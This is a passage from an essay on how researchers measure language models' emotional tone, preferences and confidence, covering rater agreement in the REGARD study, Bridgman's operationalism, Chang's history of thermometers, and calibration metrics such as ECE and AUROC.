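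A researcher could miss all this by checking the self-reports only against judge models. For responsiveness, that correlation was 0.53, which might have persuaded the researcher that the questionnaire was valid, although its correlation with the human ratings was 0.18. The gap rests on 25 models and a single test at p = 0.04, so it may not hold up. If it does, the judges and the self-reports share something that people don't see in the replies. Length, formatting and exclamation marks are unlikely explanations, because the correlation between self-reports and judges persisted when Contreras controlled for all of them.

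## Arousal as readers and judge models rate it

People and judge models can agree about a reply's arousal only if they use the same definition of the word. Most researchers who rate emotional tone take theirs from the circumplex model, which the psychologist James Russell published in 1980. It places feelings around a circle on two axes. Valence runs from displeasure to pleasure, and arousal runs from sleepy or calm to alert or excited. *Studying exercise-induced affect in older adults* gives excitement as a typical example of high arousal with pleasure, anxiety of high arousal with displeasure, contentment of low arousal with pleasure, and lethargy of low arousal with displeasure. Ines's arousal rating of 6 for the budget reply therefore doesn't show whether the chatbot sounds alarmed or eager.

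### A second pair of axes

David Watson and Auke Tellegen later described the same plane with axes turned by 45 degrees. Positive activation runs from sluggish to excited, and negative activation from relaxed to distressed. If v is valence and a is arousal, both measured from neutral and in comparable units, then

positive activation = (a + v) / √2

negative activation = (a − v) / √2

An eager reply with arousal a = 1 and valence v = 1 has a positive activation of 1.41 and a negative activation of 0. An alarmed reply with a = 1 and v = −1 has a positive activation of 0 and a negative activation of 1.41. The two replies differ only in valence on Russell's axes, but they differ on both of Watson and Tellegen's axes. Each pair of numbers can be computed from the other, so neither description leaves anything out.

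The names of the rotated axes have caused confusion. Watson and Tellegen first called them "positive affect" and "negative affect". According to *Affective Determinants of Physical Activity*, many authors kept these labels after a later paper replaced them, and readers came to think the axes stood for pure pleasure and pure displeasure. *Beyond the bipolar*, for instance, cites the rotated model as evidence that positive and negative affect can be present together. But by the formulas above, someone high on both axes is highly aroused and neutral in valence, which is not the same as feeling pleasure and displeasure at once. *There is no happiness in positive affect* describes the two models as complementary.

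The two pairs of axes fit the data equally well, as with any rotation, but a causal finding could favour one pair. If one process in the brain raised arousal regardless of valence, and another changed only valence, Russell's axes would correspond to separate causes. *Understanding shame, guilt, embarrassment and pride* attributes to circumplex theorists the view that these axes have separate causes, but it also lists rival pairs, such as tension and energy or approach and withdrawal.

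Such a finding about brains would not carry over to the tone of a text, which consists in the wording. For tone alone, the choice of axes seems to be a choice of frame. (Researchers can also look for arousal in a model's activations, where one pair might turn out to have a better claim.)

### The REGARD study

The fullest recent data on how people and judge models rate arousal come from *REGARD* (Chetvergov, Evseev and colleagues, 2026), which had 19 language models write on 500 people, places, organisations, events, social groups and countries from twelve post-Soviet states. The main prompt, in Russian, asked what the model thought of the subject and requested four or five sentences with a clear stance. This prompt and two alternative wordings produced 28,500 replies. Two judge models from outside the 19, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, scored every reply from 0 to 1 for valence, arousal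 and dominance (how powerful the subject appears).

The scores describe how a text portrays its subject, not the condition of the model that wrote it. When two models wrote about the 1988 Spitak earthquake in Armenia, YandexGPT's reply discussed seismic safety and the lessons of the past and scored 0.60 for arousal. Gemma-4-26B's reply described a colossal catastrophe that left an unhealed wound and scored 0.95. The scale would fit the budget reply badly, because any alarm in it seems to be the chatbot's own and not part of how it describes the budget.

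Average arousal ranged from 0.34 for YandexGPT to 0.58 for GLM-4.7, while average valence ranged only from 0.61 to 0.76. Models with lower average arousal tended to give more generic answers, with a correlation of −0.81 between average arousal and the share of generic answers across the 19 models. The judge flagged 55 per cent of YandexGPT's replies as generic but only 1.2 per cent of GLM-4.7's. Since the same judge rated both arousal and genericness, part of this correlation may reflect how it scores formulaic prose.

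Chetvergov and colleagues sorted the models into three groups by their average scores and their share of generic answers. The most expressive group averaged 0.53 for arousal and the most evasive 0.36. Some gap was inevitable because arousal had helped to define the groups. But when the researchers removed the replies flagged as generic, the gap shrank only from 0.17 to 0.14, which suggests that generic replies account for little of it. Country of origin did not explain the grouping, and Russian-developed models appeared in all three groups.

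However, the gap narrowed when the prompt was "Tell me about" the subject, and narrowed further when it was "Describe your attitude toward" the subject, which means nearly the same thing as the main prompt. The study therefore supports claims about how these models write in response to a particular question in Russian, not about how expressive they are in general.

The choice of axes also affects how the results are described. Gemma-4-26B and YandexGPT have almost the same average valence (0.746 and 0.748) but differ by 0.236 in arousal. On the rotated axes, they differ by about 0.17 in both positive and negative activation. It is true that the models differ in arousal but not in valence, but someone using the rotated axes would have reported two moderate differences instead of one large one.

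### How far the raters agreed

The two judges' scores for individual replies correlated at 0.887 for valence but only 0.461 for arousal. On average, their arousal scores for the same reply differed by 0.178, about three quarters of the distance between the calmest and the most intense model. Yet when Chetvergov and colleagues ranked the 19 models by average arousal, the two judges' rankings were very similar (rank correlation 0.93).

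Fifteen people also rated a sample of 300 replies, with three ratings per reply, without knowing which model had written what. To measure their agreement, the researchers used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 at chance level:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

For numerical ratings, Dₒ is usually the average squared difference between two people's ratings of the same reply, and Dₑ is the same average for two ratings drawn at random from the whole collection. Alpha was 0.527 for valence and 0.284 for arousal, which means that Dₒ for arousal was about 72 per cent of Dₑ.

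These low figures do not mean that the people and the judges were scoring different things. An average of several raters is steadier than one rater's score. If r is the reliability of a single rater, the average of n raters has a reliability of

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The average of three people's arousal ratings has a reliability of 0.543, using alpha as r. The average of the two judges' ratings has a reliability of 0.631, using the correlation between the judges as r. If both averages reflected the same differences between replies, and the raters' deviations were independent, the averages should correlate at √(0.543 × 0.631), or about 0.59. The actual correlation was 0.565.

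| Axis | Correlation between the judges | Alpha among people | Average judge and average person | Expected if both track the same thing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.887 | 0.527 | 0.845 | 0.85 |
| Arousal | 0.461 | 0.284 | 0.565 | 0.59 |
| Dominance | 0.675 | 0.207 | 0.513 | 0.59 |

The calculation is rough, partly because the correlations between the judges come from all the replies, not just the 300 that people rated. But it suggests that what the two judges' arousal scores have in common is close to what the people's scores have in common. The match is poorer for dominance, where the judges agreed with each other fairly well but people agreed less than on anything else.

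Several judges can also make the same mistake. The judges gave a reply about the mathematician Lotfi Zadeh an average arousal score of 0.50, while people gave it an average of 0.25. Chetvergov and colleagues think phrases about the importance of Zadeh's work raised the judges' scores but did not strike people as emotionally intense.

How subjective a state seems also depends partly on the axes used to describe it. If valence and arousal scores varied equally and were uncorrelated, the judges would correlate at about 0.67 on both positive and negative activation, halfway between 0.887 and 0.461. Researchers using those axes would not have found one dimension more contentious than the other.

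### Three explanations of the disagreement

The disagreement about individual replies could be random error, such as lapses of attention in people or the random sampling of tokens in judge models. It could also come from stable differences between raters, as when one rater always gives more weight to exclamation marks than another. Or there may be no fact about how aroused a reply is. We would expect different results under each explanation if raters scored the same reply repeatedly.

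| Explanation | One rater's repeated scores for a reply | Each rater's average over many repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | They vary | The averages converge |
| Stable differences | They stay much the same | The averages stay apart, in the same direction each time |
| No fact | They may vary or stay the same | The averages may stay apart, and no further evidence favours one over another |

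REGARD can't separate random error from stable differences between judges, because each judge scored each reply only once. The near-identical rankings of the models can't separate them either. If a judge's score for a single reply is typically off by 0.2, the error in the average over 500 replies is 0.2/√500, or about 0.009, which is small compared with a range of 0.24. The errors cancel in this way if they are random, but also if the judge has a fixed quirk about each reply, as long as the quirks don't favour one model over another. We would expect a rank correlation of 0.93 in both cases.

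Averaging the same judge's repeated scores for the same reply would remove only the random error. Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026), in *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, tested repeated scoring on 15 recorded calls to a Polish call centre, divided into 552 segments. Three models analysed the recordings and transcripts four times each, producing 213 measures that ranged from word counts to the caller's emotions. For arousal in the text, the reliability of a single run was between about 0.69 and 0.84, compared with 0.84 to 0.93 for valence. The arousal scores therefore had more random error, but not a great deal.

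If two judges had reliabilities in that range, measured the same quantity and differed only by chance, their scores would correlate between 0.72 and 0.80. REGARD's judges correlated at 0.461. Random error alone could explain this only if it made up more than half of the variance in their scores. That is possible, since the two studies used different models and material, but it seems unlikely.

Averaging also failed to make the models in the call-centre study agree. With single runs, 31 of the 213 measures had a reliability of at least 0.9 in all three models, and nine of those 31 had nearly the same values in all three. When Krzemińska and colleagues averaged the four runs, 89 measures reached that level of reliability, but only 19 of them had nearly the same values across the models. Each model became more consistent with itself but often still disagreed with the others, as one would expect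 if the differences between them were stable.

The models also did much worse at estimating how far a caller's arousal had shifted than at estimating its level. The reliability of their shift estimates was between −0.05 and 0.17. A program that responded whenever a caller seemed to be getting more agitated would mostly be responding to noise.

### Quirks that repeat

A larger experiment measured stable differences directly. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, including arousal and valence, with five repetitions each. They split every rating into parts:

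yᵢⱼₖ = μ + τᵢ + βⱼ + ιᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼₖ

μ is the overall average, τ is the part of word i's rating that all the models share, and β is model j's general tendency to rate high or low. ι is model j's further deviation on word i, and ε is the variation between repetitions. If Ines scored every reply two points higher than Karl, the difference would be in β, and subtracting it would make their scores match. If she scores this reply higher because of its exclamation mark but scores other replies lower than he does, the difference is in ι, and subtracting a constant from her scores won't remove it.

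The models' quirks accounted for 22.6 per cent of the variance in arousal ratings and 4.8 per cent in valence ratings. A model's quirks on one scale were easier to predict from its own quirks on the other 13 scales than from other models' quirks, which would be unlikely if the quirks were noise. This is good evidence that models differ stably in how they rate arousal and differ less in how they rate valence.

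The size of the contrast is less certain, because the prompts for the two scales differed. The arousal scale ran backwards, from 1 for excited to 9 for calm, so a model that reversed the scale for some words would appear to have quirks in how it rated them. The prompt also told the models to rate how they "felt" while reading each word. That wording comes from a study of human readers, and the answers are not evidence that the models felt anything. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the quirks persist when the models rate longer texts.

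### Different readings of the question

Some stable differences may arise because raters understand the question differently. Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Affect Analysis*, tested how well image-processing models could predict people's emotional responses to pictures. They measured agreement among the people themselves by split-half reliability, the correlation between the average ratings of two halves of a panel. For 480 AI-generated pictures, each rated by 50 to 70 people, the reliability was 0.96 for how calm a picture made people feel but only 0.69 for how aroused.

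The difference in agreement is even larger for individual raters. If each half had about 30 people, the formula for averages implies that two single raters would correlate at about 0.44 for "calm" and 0.07 for "aroused". In Russell's model these are opposite ends of one axis, so people who agree about one should agree about the other. They don't, probably because raters share an understanding of "calm" but not of "aroused". Nowicki and colleagues mention a common complaint that arousal lumps together bodily activation, alertness, energy and salience.

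They treat the agreement between the halves, 0.69, as a ceiling for the models. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model overall, correlated with people's ratings at 0.39 for "aroused", or 56 per cent of the ceiling, and reached 68 per cent for arousal in an older picture library. Noise in people's ratings doesn't account for this shortfall. The ceiling should be higher than 0.69, because the average of the full panel is more reliable than that of either half. A model that knew the long-run average rating of every picture would correlate with the panel's average at about 0.90. The shortfall also varies between models, since the much smaller InternVL-3.5 8B reached a correlation of 0.56 on the same question.

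### When trained raters barely agree

Training does not always give raters a common understanding. Kim (2026), in *The Curve Was Stable. The Judgment Was Not*, reports a study of "interpretative collapse", which happens when a model responding to a moral dilemma stops keeping both sides of it in view. This is a different construct from arousal, but it too requires raters to judge the character of a text. Three trained raters each gave a yes-or-no verdict on 1,500 replies. Pairs of raters gave the same verdict about 57 per cent of the time, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.04 to 0.05. Kappa is

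κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate to expect by chance, given how often each rater says yes. The figures imply a pₑ of about 0.55. Two people who ignored the replies and said yes at random a third of the time would agree about that often.

Despite this, the estimated probability of collapse rose smoothly with the unpredictability of the models' word choices, and the fitted curves accounted for 93 to 94 per cent of the variance. Kim combined the human verdicts with a statistical calibration, which may have produced some of the smoothness. In any case, an orderly pattern in the averages doesn't show that raters agree about individual cases, or that they share a clear idea of what they are rating. The same caution applies to REGARD's rank correlation of 0.93, although its human raters agreed well beyond chance.

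Kim lists several possible causes of the disagreement, including real differences in values, ambiguity, different thresholds and error, and does not choose between them. No rater judged the same reply twice, so the data could not have distinguished a fixed threshold from a passing mistake.

### Whether a fact is missing

REGARD makes it very implausible that arousal scores, as ratings of a text's tone, correspond to nothing in the replies. People and judge models rated the replies without seeing each other's scores, and their averages still correlated at 0.565. A weaker version of the claim that there is no fact about arousal is harder to rule out. There may be a fact that one reply about the earthquake is more intense than the other, but none about whether a middling reply deserves 0.5 or 0.6.

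Stable differences between raters would not establish even the modest version, since consistent raters may still be misreading a reply or using different baselines. To check for this, a study could give raters the same definition of arousal and the same set of replies for comparison, then have them score the reply again. The results for "calm" and "aroused" suggest that a clearer question could remove much of the disagreement. If the raters still differed, and nothing else about the reply favoured either score, it would be reasonable to conclude that the word "arousal" doesn't determine which score is right. None of these studies took raters through all of those steps.

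Researchers can also keep the disagreement in the result. *Affective Sovereignty and the Epistemic Gap* describes a way to measure emotional meaning that uses the full distribution of annotators' labels instead of the majority label. The distribution is explicitly relative to a protocol and is not meant to reveal anyone's true inner state. On this approach, it is a fact that REGARD's annotators, with their instructions and sliders, rated the reply about Zadeh 0.25 for arousal on average.

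## Operationalism, or defining a state by its test

One could go further than reporting arousal scores relative to a protocol and adopt operationalism, the view that arousal is nothing more than what some such procedure records. Every arousal score would then be correct by the standards of its own procedure, and arousal would seem to depend on who chooses the procedure.

### Bridgman's two lengths

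The American physicist Percy Bridgman had practical reasons for thinking about what measurements mean. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), by the philosopher Hasok Chang, Bridgman produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him, and he had to keep inventing new gauges because every existing one failed. Bridgman was also impressed by Einstein's treatment of simultaneity. Einstein asked how anyone would find out whether two distant events happen at the same time. The procedure gives different answers to observers in relative motion, although physicists had assumed that the events either are simultaneous or aren't.

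Bridgman (1927), in *The Logic of Modern Physics*, concluded that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". His main example is length. To measure a house, one lays a rod along it repeatedly and counts how many times the rod fits. To measure a large piece of land, a surveyor measures one base line with a tape, sights distant points from both ends of the line, and calculates the other distances from the angles. This method uses beams of light instead of rods and assumes that light travels in straight lines and that Euclid's geometry holds. Bridgman calls the two concepts "tactual" and "optical" length. He thinks they should strictly have different names, and that people use one name only because nobody has found a numerical difference between the results.

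Two procedures can also give different results, as in Bridgman's example of a moving tram. One procedure is to board the tram and lay the rod along its floor. The other, which follows Einstein, is to station people with synchronised clocks along the street. At an agreed moment, the two people level with the tram's ends mark their positions, and someone measures the distance between the marks. If the tram is standing still, the two results are the same. If it is 10 metres long by the rod and moves at six tenths of the speed of light, the marks will be 8 metres apart (10 × √(1 − 0.36)). For Bridgman, these are two concepts of length, and a question about the tram's length is incomplete until someone says which concept they mean.

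### Working definitions

Psychologists adopted Bridgman's idea more eagerly than physicists did. Edwin Boring had already written in 1923 that intelligence is what the tests test, and his student S. S. Stevens became the idea's most forceful promoter. But many psychologists who gave operational definitions seem to have meant something weaker than Bridgman did. Edward Tolman, for example, proposed to define a rat's demand for food by withholding food for some hours and counting how often the rat would cross an electrified grid to reach it. Green (1992), in *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts*, argues that Tolman believed in an inner state behind the crossings, the kind of unobserved thing that Bridgman had wanted operations to replace.

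The philosopher Uljana Feest thinks that most early psychologists used operational definitions as tools. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Feest's view that they were "partially and temporarily" specifying how they used a word. In an interview with Sutton (2025), *Scientific research, in my mind, is still a human activity at heart*, Feest gives the example of implicit memory. Under some conditions, people did badly on ordinary memory tests but well on priming tests, which detect whether earlier exposure to something influences a later response. Psychologists concluded that there was a distinct kind of memory and provisionally defined it by the priming tests so that they could study it, while remaining free to add other tests later.

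A researcher could likewise define a chatbot's arousal, for now, as the number of exclamation marks and urgent words in its replies, and revise the definition when "All fine!!!" comes out as agitated. A working definition of this kind leaves open whether the test detects the state, and whether there is a single state to detect. (Feest also doubts that facts about psychological kinds are completely independent of human beings, but one can accept her account of working definitions without sharing that doubt.)

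### From tests to observers

Only Bridgman's stronger thesis supports the argument that behavioural states depend on the observer:

1. A behavioural state is nothing more than what a test for it records.
2. Different observers use different tests.
3. So different observers record different states.
4. So which state a system is in depends on the observer.

The second premise is often true. One researcher may judge a model's certainty by its wording, and another by the probabilities it assigns to its tokens. But the premise depends on researchers' habits. If every laboratory adopted the same test, the argument would no longer apply, even if operationalism were right.

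Step 3 follows from the premises, but it implies that Ines and Karl do not disagree about the budget reply. Her 6 and his 3 are values of different things, like the tram's 10 metres and 8 metres, so both can be right.

Step 4 does not follow. The score varies with the test, and observers can swap tests. If Ines scores replies by a written rule, Karl can apply her rule and will also get 6. The score is therefore at most frame-relative. The argument would also need the premise that nobody can perform another person's operations. Bridgman believed something close to this. In a 1939 lecture, he said that the checking and judging that make up science were as private as his toothache. This dismayed many of his followers, who valued operations because they were public.

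Even when the test is Ines's unaided impression of a reply, anyone can show her the reply and write down the number she gives it. Karl can't have her impressions, which makes it more plausible that the result is private to her. But the result is a fact about how the reply strikes Ines, and Karl can know it as well as she does.

### Too many concepts and no mistakes

The first premise also has problems. The philosopher L. J. Russell pointed out in 1928 that if rulers and triangulation measure different lengths, then so do two rulers, two people with one ruler, or one person using it on two occasions. In *Operationism again*, Green considers this objection decisive. Carl Hempel later complained that, under this premise, concepts would multiply endlessly and science would lose any chance of a simple, unified account of nature.

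The problem is worse for language models because their tests are easy to vary. *AI Behavioral Science* (2026) points out that outputs change with the wording, order, language and framing of a prompt, and that a provider can update a model between tests. Under strict operationalism, every paraphrase of "How agitated is this reply?" would define a new kind of arousal.

Bridgman would allow one name for all of these as long as their results agreed. Green replies that agreement means nothing unless there is a concept apart from the operations. A thermometer in the mouth and a tape measure around the belly might both read 37 by coincidence, but if the two readings rose and fell together in thousands of people, we would look for a common cause. Bridgman suggested that when we call something unobserved real, we mean that several independent operations lead to it. He thought that the stress inside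 a solid body passed this test but that an electric field did not, because it can be detected only through the forces and charges that define it. This criterion is sensible, but someone who accepts that tests can share a common cause has given up the first premise.

Another objection, which the philosopher Donald Gillies emphasised, is that a test can't fail to measure a concept it defines. In Contreras's study, the models' questionnaire answers about their own guardedness did not match people's ratings of their replies. An operationalist would have to say that the questionnaire correctly measured guardedness as it defines the term, which would leave research on construct validity nothing to investigate.

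Operationalists can still recognise a botched measurement. Bridgman's instructions for measuring a house include correcting for the temperature of the rod, so anyone who forgets the correction has not carried out the operation. But it is hard to see why the correction belongs in the instructions unless we already think the house does not get shorter when the rod gets warmer. That is a belief about the house's length apart from any particular measurement with a rod.

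An operationalist also cannot say that one test improves on another. In Green's example, most people would say that an electronic watch measures time better than a spring-driven one. If each watch defined its own time, neither could be better. REGARD's judge models seem to have overrated the reply about Zadeh. For an operationalist, a new judge that avoided this would not be more accurate, because it would be measuring something else.

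### How thermometers improved

A critic of operationalism still has to explain how anyone could know that a test has improved without an independent standard to check it against. Chang's history of the thermometer offers an explanation.

Early thermometers contained different liquids. Their makers marked 0 where water freezes and 100 where it boils, but between those points their readings differed. In a table from NYU lecture notes on Chang's book *Inventing Temperature*, a mercury thermometer reads 50 when an alcohol thermometer reads 44 and a water thermometer reads 26. To find out which liquid expands evenly as it gets warmer, one would have to compare its volume with the true temperature, which only a thermometer could measure.

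In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault required only that thermometers of the same type agree in the same situation, even if they were built differently. Air thermometers met this requirement better than their rivals. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* stresses that this was not final proof, since one could always vary some other feature of the instruments. But it gave scientists a reason to prefer air thermometers without already knowing the true temperature.

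The fixed points needed correction too. Water can become hotter than its usual boiling point without boiling, so Henry Cavendish recommended exposing the thermometer only to the steam. Chang calls this kind of process epistemic iteration, in which people start from an imperfect body of knowledge and use what they learn with it to correct it.

The potter Josiah Wedgwood needed to measure the heat of his kilns, which were hot enough to vaporise mercury and melt glass. He measured how much pieces of clay shrank in the heat and assumed that the shrinkage was proportional to temperature. By his conversion, his air furnace reached 21,877 degrees Fahrenheit. The chemist John Frederic Daniell objected that silver melts soon after it reaches a bright red heat, and that the extra fuel and draught needed to melt it could not possibly account for the temperature difference implied by Wedgwood's scale.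 Daniell relied on what every chemist knew about fires and crucibles, not on a more accurate reading. According to the NYU notes, the standards used by Wedgwood's other critics were each as poorly founded as his, and their main strength was that they agreed with one another.

Chang concludes that a concept can get its meaning from many practical operations that are not measurements, such as heating and melting. A thermometer can therefore be wrong even before anyone has a theory of temperature. Chang presents this as a way to develop operationalism, and it does keep concepts tied to what people do. But Chang has to drop the claim that a concept means nothing more than the procedure for measuring it, and the argument for observer-dependence needs that claim.

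Arousal scores could improve in a similar way. A judge that rates a birthday greeting as more agitated than a cry for help is wrong for the same sort of reason as Wedgwood's clay. Researchers could change its instructions, check whether it now agrees better with itself and with other judges, and repeat. This might not work. If the better thermometers had kept disagreeing, physicists would have had little reason to think that temperature was a single quantity, and the same would apply to arousal if the judges kept disagreeing.

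### When two tests of a preference disagree

If two tests of a state give different results, a strict operationalist must say that there are two states. Everyone else must also consider that there may be one state that at least one of the tests measures badly, or that there may be no such state. Preferences are a good case for comparing these explanations because one can ask a model what it prefers and also observe what it chooses.

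Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, did both with three of Anthropic's Claude models. They first asked each model hundreds of times what it would like to talk about. They then let the model move through a virtual environment with four rooms, each containing 20 letters. The letters in one room concerned the topics the model had named. The other three rooms contained coding problems, repetitive tasks, and criticism of the model. In some sessions, after the model had read four letters, the favourite room began to cost 20 coins to enter and the critical room only 2. In others, the model earned 2 coins for entering the favourite room and 20 for the critical one. Each model completed ten sessions under each condition.

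The table shows the average share of letters that came from the favourite room. A model that read equally in all four rooms would score 25 per cent.

| Model | Free choice | Entry fees | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26% | 27% | 19% |

When Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 could choose freely, their behaviour matched their stated preferences. Tagliabue and Dung argue that if independent measures agree across many conditions, the best explanation is that they measure the same thing. However, the evidence that the models preferred the topics they named is weaker than it looks, because no room contained an interesting topic the model had not named. A general tendency to choose open-ended discussion over chores and insults would have produced much the same result.

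Once rewards were offered, Sonnet 4 read an average of 4.6 critical letters per session and only 2.5 favourite ones. An operationalist would say that it has one preference without rewards and another with them. It is simpler to suppose that one interest competes with a tendency to collect coins, just as someone who likes walking may still take the bus when it rains. If so, the model's choices should shift gradually as the payments grow, but the experiment used only one set of payments. The coins also had no stated use, so it is unclear what they were worth to the models.

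Claude 3.7 Sonnet often named AI and creativity as topics, but it showed almost no preference for them in the rooms. In four of its ten free sessions, it read exactly two letters in every room. It may have had no preference, or a habit of covering every room equally may have hidden a preference.

Tagliabue and Dung also gave the models a 42-item questionnaire about wellbeing, with total scores from 42 to 294. Opus 4 averaged 178 with the basic prompt and 204 when it had to put its answer in a code block. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 210 to 253 when it first had to judge whether an unrelated dialogue was suitable for a newspaper. The scores barely varied between runs with the same prompt, so the shifts were not noise. Strict operationalism implies that Opus 4 has two kinds of wellbeing, one for each prompt, and that the scores of 178 and 204 measure them without error. Tagliabue and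 Dung conclude that the scores do not track one stable state of welfare. That seems right, but the results can't show whether the questionnaire measures a real state badly or there is no such state.

*AI Behavioral Science* recommends reporting how much a result varies across many paraphrases and formats. Researchers can then give a definite score for each prompt without claiming that any one prompt reveals the model's true wellbeing. This treats the score as frame-relative, which does not require accepting operationalism.

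A small 2026 experiment compared two kinds of self-report from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. The experimenter asked the model to condense some meeting notes, scolded it for eight turns, and then continued for four more turns in one of six ways, ranging from apology and praise to more scolding. After every turn, the model rated how it was doing from 1 to 7. The experimenter later showed the model pairs of complete transcripts and asked which experience had been better. Each pair appeared twice, with the labels swapped, and the model chose the same transcript both times in 55 of 84 comparisons.

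These choices did not consistently follow the ratings. One comparison paired a conversation that ended in apology and praise with a version that rearranged the same turns to end in scolding. In one set of transcripts, the ratings added up to 48.4 for the apology ending and 52.8 for the scolding ending, but the model chose the apology ending with a probability of 1.00. The final rating did not reliably predict the choices either. Adding four turns of sharp complaints to one conversation lowered the final rating from 1.85 to 1.29, yet the model preferred the longer version with a probability of 0.82. A formula that gave later turns more weight might still connect the ratings to the choices.

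The retrospective question seems to measure how well a conversation appears to have gone, which any reader of the transcript could judge. Two further results count against the idea that the model has separate momentary and retrospective states, much as people have both implicit and ordinary memory. First, the experimenter reworded the question about the transcripts to focus on the model itself, on the user, or on the assistant's performance. In all 31 pairs where the model chose consistently under each wording, it chose the same transcript under all three. Second, three other models, which had taken no part in the conversations, agreed with Llama-3.1-70B in 122 of the 131 comparisons where both made a stable choice. The turn-by-turn ratings may measure something else, but to show that it is a state of the model, researchers would have to find that the ratings predict something other than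 more ratings, such as whether the model ends a conversation when it has the option.

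## Certainty and the ways of reading it off a model

Researchers can check a model's reports of certainty against the correct answers to factual questions, not just against more reports. If a model says it is 90 per cent sure of each of a hundred answers, they can use an answer key to count how many are correct. Certainty therefore seems to be the behavioural state most likely to have a ground truth, although the word has at least three senses and an answer key directly settles questions about only one of them.

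### Tone, belief and calibration

Certainty can mean how confident a text sounds. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), five people rated sentences for this on a scale from 0 to 100. They gave "If I recall correctly, it might have been 26 October 2021" scores between 45 and 65, and a sentence that began "I'm positive" scores between 85 and 95.

In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) keep the spread of such scores as part of the result. They describe a sentence's tone by a Beta distribution, a curve over the probabilities that readers take the sentence to convey. Its average is α/(α + β), and the larger the sum α + β, the more closely readers agree. A rough fit to the five scores gives an average of 0.55 and a sum of about 39 for the hesitant sentence, and an average of 0.90 and a sum of about 61 for the confident one.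 When a model's tone doesn't match its accuracy, they correct the average but leave the sum unchanged, because there is no right amount of agreement among readers to adjust it to.

Models also interpret these phrases differently from people. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), 19 models assigned numbers to 11 probability phrases. The numbers for "possible" varied most between models, and the models tended to give higher numbers than people did.

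Certainty can also be a degree of belief, which philosophers call a credence. A treasurer with a credence of 0.75 that the hall hire is in the budget twice thinks it likely but is not sure. Her credence helps to explain what she does, such as whether she checks again before deleting an entry. A person's tone can differ from their credence. An accountant who is sure of an error may still write "I think" out of politeness, and Karl reads the budget reply in roughly this way.

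Finally, certainty can be an estimate of how likely an answer is to be correct, and a good estimate is calibrated. A system is calibrated if it is right about 80 per cent of the time when its confidence is 80 per cent, and likewise at every other level. Researchers usually sort answers into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error, or ECE:

ECE = Σᵢ (nᵢ / n) × |accᵢ − confᵢ|

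Bin i contains nᵢ of the n answers, accᵢ is the share of them that are correct, and confᵢ is their average confidence. Perfect calibration gives an ECE of 0.

A calibrated system's confidence scores may still not separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose two chatbots each answer 100 questions and get 60 right. One states 60 per cent every time, so its ECE is 0. The other states 100 per cent for 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 20 per cent for the other 50, of which 15 are right. It is off by ten points in both bins, so its ECE is 0.1. Yet its scores are much more useful to someone deciding which answers to check. AUROC measures this difference. It is the probability that a random correct answer has a higher score than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. The first chatbot gets 0.5, which is chance level, and the second gets 0.81.

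Whether a system is calibrated is determinate once somebody specifies the questions and how to mark the answers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) stresses that the definition depends on the set of questions, so a chatbot could be calibrated on trivia and overconfident about budgets. A single answer is neither calibrated nor miscalibrated. If the chatbot is 75 per cent confident that the hall hire is in the budget twice, finding that it was right or wrong doesn't show that it should have been more or less confident.

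### Three ways to measure confidence

*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) sorts the usual methods for measuring a model's confidence into three groups. Suppose the treasurer wants to know how confident the chatbot is that the hall hire is in the budget twice.

She could ask it to state its confidence as a percentage and take the number it writes.

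She could also ask the chatbot many times, in a new conversation each time, whether the hall hire is in there twice, and see how far the answers agree. She would group the answers by meaning, so that "Yes" and "It's in there twice" count as the same answer. If 95 of 100 answers fall in that group, the chatbot's confidence by this measure is 95 per cent.

If she has access to the model's probabilities, she could ask once and read off the probability of the token "Yes". For a longer answer, she would multiply the probabilities of its tokens. The product shrinks as the answer gets longer, so researchers often take the geometric mean instead. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 have a product of 0.36 and a geometric mean of 0.6, the square root of 0.36.

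For one-token answers, agreement and token probability are closely related. Over many runs, the share of "Yes" answers approaches the probability of "Yes" at the temperature in use. Suppose "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, and the odds are 3 to 1 in favour of "yes" at a temperature of 1. Because the formula divides the tokens' scores by the temperature T, the odds at any other temperature are

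3^(1/T) to 1

| Temperature | Odds of "yes" to "no" | Share of runs that answer "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 2 | about 1.73 to 1 | about 63% |

The sampling rule also affects how much answers vary between runs. Many programs use top-p sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold p. With a threshold of 0.7 and a temperature of 1, "yes" would be the only token left, so every run would give the same answer.

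Keeling and Street point out that if a model has credences, they should belong to the model and not depend on the user's settings. They propose a temperature of 1 and a top-p threshold of 1 as one combination that is not arbitrary. A temperature of 1 is typically used in training, and a top-p threshold of 1 leaves every token available, so the answers follow the probabilities that the model learned.

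Nakkiran and colleagues give another reason to favour a temperature of 1, at least for base models, which are trained only to predict text. If a base model gave 70 per cent of its probability to answers that were right only 60 per cent of the time, it could predict text better by lowering that probability. Training should make such easy improvements, provided the model can predict from the question alone which answers it is likely to give. The team tested this in more than 650 evaluations, with 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including very small ones.

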